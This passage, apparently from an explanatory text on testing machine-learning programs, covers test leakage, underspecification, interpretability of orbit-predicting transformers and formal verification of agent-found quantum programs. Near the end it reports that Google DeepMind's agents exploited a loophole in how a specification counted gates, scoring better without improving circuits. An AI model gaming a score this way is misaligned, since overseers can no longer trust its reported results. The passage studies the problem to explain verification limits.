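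The answers to a test can already be available without anyone realizing it. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* describes a test of Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google. Mathematicians graded 200 of its solutions and found that 13 correctly answered the question as intended. For nine of these, Aletheia had either found a solution in the research literature or arrived again at one already published there. Only four were new, so counting all 13 as discoveries would have overstated the number more than threefold. The coding tasks described earlier had a similar leak when the code's history still contained the real fix.

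A program can pass every problem in a test and still fail occasionally in use. One that fails on 0.75% of problems has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting 400 in a row right. If people used it a million times a day, it would fail about 7,500 times a day.

### Changed conditions

A new test from the same source can't distinguish programs that differ only on inputs the source never supplies. In the earlier 20-bit parity case, every example begins with a 0, and so does every string in the new test, so the wrong programs still get a perfect score. On strings that begin with a 1, the parity of all 20 bits scores 100%, the parity of the last 19 scores 0%, and the program that answers yes to all such strings scores 50%, so a few of these strings are enough to tell the programs apart.

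D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this happens in practice. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many programs that do equally well on the usual test. They trained groups of networks in the same way, changing little more than the random numbers at the start. Networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina had similar scores on the usual test, but their scores differed more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The team found similar differences in ordinary image recognition, language processing and predictions from health records.

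In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simulated orbits to predict a planet's next position from its earlier ones. A network trained on exact positions got its first prediction nearly right. But when the team gave it 50 positions and let it continue the orbit from its own predictions, the errors built up quickly, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. A test of single steps wouldn't have revealed this, for the same reason that a program trained to copy a driver can do well on recordings and still leave the track.

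The team fixed the problem by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect ones. A moderate amount worked best. The noise also changed which design looked better. With a lot of training data and no noise, networks that used exact coordinates did worse than the best networks that sorted positions into bins. With the right amount of noise, the networks that used exact coordinates did better at every size of training set.

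Testing a program under changed conditions can reveal a weakness, but passing shows only that it works under the conditions someone thought to test. The rule for dropping parts of a language model's memory, for example, looked good until its developers tried dropping 83% of the memory instead of 12%. If each of 20 features of a situation can either match training or differ from it, there are more than a million combinations.

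Choosing a network by its test results makes the test part of the search. If a hospital picks the network that does best on pictures from a new camera, it needs pictures from another camera to test that network fairly.

### What a network trained on orbits had learned

A program that follows the right rule should work even in untested conditions, so researchers try to find out which rule a network has learned. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned Newton's mechanics.

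Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. It predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² (a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, giving it the correct forces for only 1% of the points. These few examples should have been enough if it already used forces to predict orbits, but its force predictions were poor.

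The team next trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to

m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions led to the correct law every time.

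Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict so well without the right rule. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed the same next moves as the real one. A network doesn't have to distinguish between boards that allow the same moves in order to predict which moves are legal.

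Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure on orbits to how the earlier team had represented positions. That team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of numbers, random at the start. Neighbouring bins therefore began unrelated, and training only partly connected them. The best straight-line formula for recovering a coordinate from these lists had an R² of 0.86, and a law about distance is hard to learn from positions represented so imprecisely.

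When training used exact coordinates and noise, what a network learned depended on how far back in its input it could use information. The table gives the R² for estimating two kinds of quantity from the network's internal values.

| Earlier positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, while the network with two positions seems to compute a force. The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who chose by prediction error would have picked it, even though it was further from Newton's law.

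There is a simple reason why two positions favour forces. Over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to work out something close to the acceleration. This also means that a correct prediction nearly contains the force, which may be part of why it is so easy to read out. The readout is weaker evidence than a test in which the network has to use the force for a new task.

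### Same answers, different algorithms

Networks that get every answer right can also differ inside. The network in the earlier modular addition example adds angles on a circle. On a clock face, the angles of 9 and 5 add up to the angle of 2. *The Clock and the Pizza (2023)* found that some networks do the same task with another method, called "pizza", which uses the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, as does the midpoint of 8 and 6, while the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies in the direction of 1. These pairs all add up to 2, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 1 and 7, so the line identifies the answer.

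The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 10 and 4. Their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every such line, so the network also has to arrange the numbers around other circles. When the researchers varied a network's width and the strength of its attention (the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions), it switched abruptly between the two methods. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza method at once.

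How different the methods are is debatable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks (2025)* describes both as versions of one approach. Each group of units narrows the answer to numbers a certain distance apart, and combining groups with different spacings leaves only one number. Similarly, a number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 must be 8. Two networks can therefore count as using the same algorithm at one level of detail and different algorithms at another.

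The difference may matter when someone changes the network later. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning (2025)* compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, one trained by gradient descent and the other evolved over many rounds in which people picked the pictures they liked. In the evolved network for a picture of a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In the trained one, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense. The paper's hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to split one piece of knowledge into several copies and tangle it with unrelated ones. If so, it would be harder to change one thing through further training without damaging others. But drawing a single picture is a very different task from predicting text, and a large model might be better organized.

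### The limits of reading weights

Most readouts start from a quantity the researcher already has in mind. Liu and colleagues could look for forces and ellipses because Newton and Kepler had described them, and they acknowledge that their method wouldn't discover an unknown law. The results also depend on how the researcher describes the quantity. In Othello, labeling each piece as black or white gave different results from labeling it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

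A successful readout shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Changing the internal value and seeing the output change as predicted is better evidence that it does, and researchers have done this for modular addition. Readouts can also succeed by accident. A formula with 768 adjustable numbers can usually match any 768 values exactly, even when it reads from a network with random weights. The readout therefore needs its own fresh test data. A researcher who tries hundreds of readouts and reports the best has the same problem as the developer with 1,000 candidates.

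The other obstacle is size. Researchers can explain most of the calculation in a small network trained on one arithmetic task, but usually only a few parts of a language model with billions of weights. The unexplained parts could still change what the model does on an unusual input.

### Proof

A proof can show that a program is correct on every input. For example, a program can compute parity by starting with the first bit as its answer, then using "exclusive or" to combine that answer with each later bit in turn. The starting answer is correct because the parity of a single bit is the bit itself. If the answer is correct after k bits, combining it with the next bit makes it correct after k + 1. The program is therefore correct for any number of bits, which no finite set of tests could establish.

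Google DeepMind announced on 23 November 2026 that it had used proofs to search for quantum programs (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*). Some of these programs are for quantum computers far larger than any that exist, and ordinary computers can't simulate them in general, so the search couldn't score candidates in the usual way, by running them.

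For each of five problems, researchers wrote a specification in the formal language Lean. It stated what the program had to do and how to count the computing resources it used, and left blanks for the program, the resource count and the proofs. Teams of agents based on Google's Gemini 4 model filled in the blanks. Lean checked the proofs in a separate environment, where a verifier also confirmed that the agents hadn't changed any definition in the specification or added any assumptions. Teams could therefore build on each other's solutions without reading the code.

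For four of the problems, the measure of resource use was the number of qubits (the units of quantum information) times the number of T gates, which are operations that take a lot of resources on error-corrected quantum computers.

| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine of a 25-bit number | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290 times |
| How fusion fuel slows a particle | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
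| Motion of a molecule after it absorbs light | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

In the fifth problem, a search for marked items in a list, the new programs needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries.

Most of the largest reduction, the one for the arcsine, came from programs that could be tested without proof. The agents first considered only a restricted kind of program that an ordinary computer can test in seconds. This alone lowered the figure to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 260 times below the earlier one. Lifting the restriction and relying on Lean then lowered it by another 11%. But proof was essential for the three large simulations, because no computer could have tested them.

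Lean's check also doesn't establish that the earlier costs are the right baseline. The best published cost for the enzyme was 2.26 × 10¹², but the team lowered it before comparing by adding other researchers' later improvements. That choice is fair, but it halves the reported gain. Infobae notes that the figures are the company's own and that its announcement mentions no independent evaluation. Anyone can rerun the proof check because the team published the specifications and solutions, but judging the comparisons takes an expert.

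### What the specification leaves out

A proof establishes only the statement being proved. Suppose someone specifies a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

The same thing can happen with claims about how many operations a program uses. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of swapping two qubits with three operations of a certain type. An agent could prove that some circuit swaps the qubits and separately prove that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1. Both proofs would be valid, but neither would show that the circuit uses three operations. In larger programs, the count might omit repeated runs or treat a routine made up of many operations as one.

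Google DeepMind's agents found a loophole of this kind. Some candidates exploited how the specification counted one type of gate and scored better without improving the circuit, so the researchers had to revise the specification. A search can therefore hack a proof-based score too, although the loophole has to be in the specification if the verifier works correctly.

The fusion specification is a simplified model of real fuel, with one fast particle and 218 electrons moving among 216 fixed protons. The proof guarantees that the program simulates this model to the stated accuracy, but experiments have to show how well the model describes real fuel. The resource estimates also leave out hardware layout and the details of error correction. Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge that the full simulations need far more resources than the first error-corrected machines are likely to have.

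A specification can also be too strict. In the molecule example, the program has to be correct even for starting states that can't occur in nature, because the earlier method was. A program that needs less computation but is correct only for states that can occur would fail the check.

People therefore still have to read the specification, but it can be much shorter than the proof. Zhang and colleagues count about 193,000 lines of Lean code for a quantum attack on a widely used form of encryption. Once someone has checked their general framework, a reviewer needs to read only 0.43% of these, or about 830 lines. Lines are a rough measure of effort, since one subtle definition can take longer to understand than a hundred routine ones.

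Misreadings are common. Of Aletheia's 200 graded solutions, 50 were correct only under an unintended reading of the problem, while 13 solved the intended problem. These solutions were written in ordinary prose, but a valid formal proof of the wrong statement would be no more useful.

For many tasks, nobody can write the specification. The small "exclusive or" network has only four possible inputs, so checking all four proves whether it is correct. But there are 2^400 possible black-and-white pictures of 20 by 20 pixels, too many to check, and nobody can state exactly which of them show a water bird.
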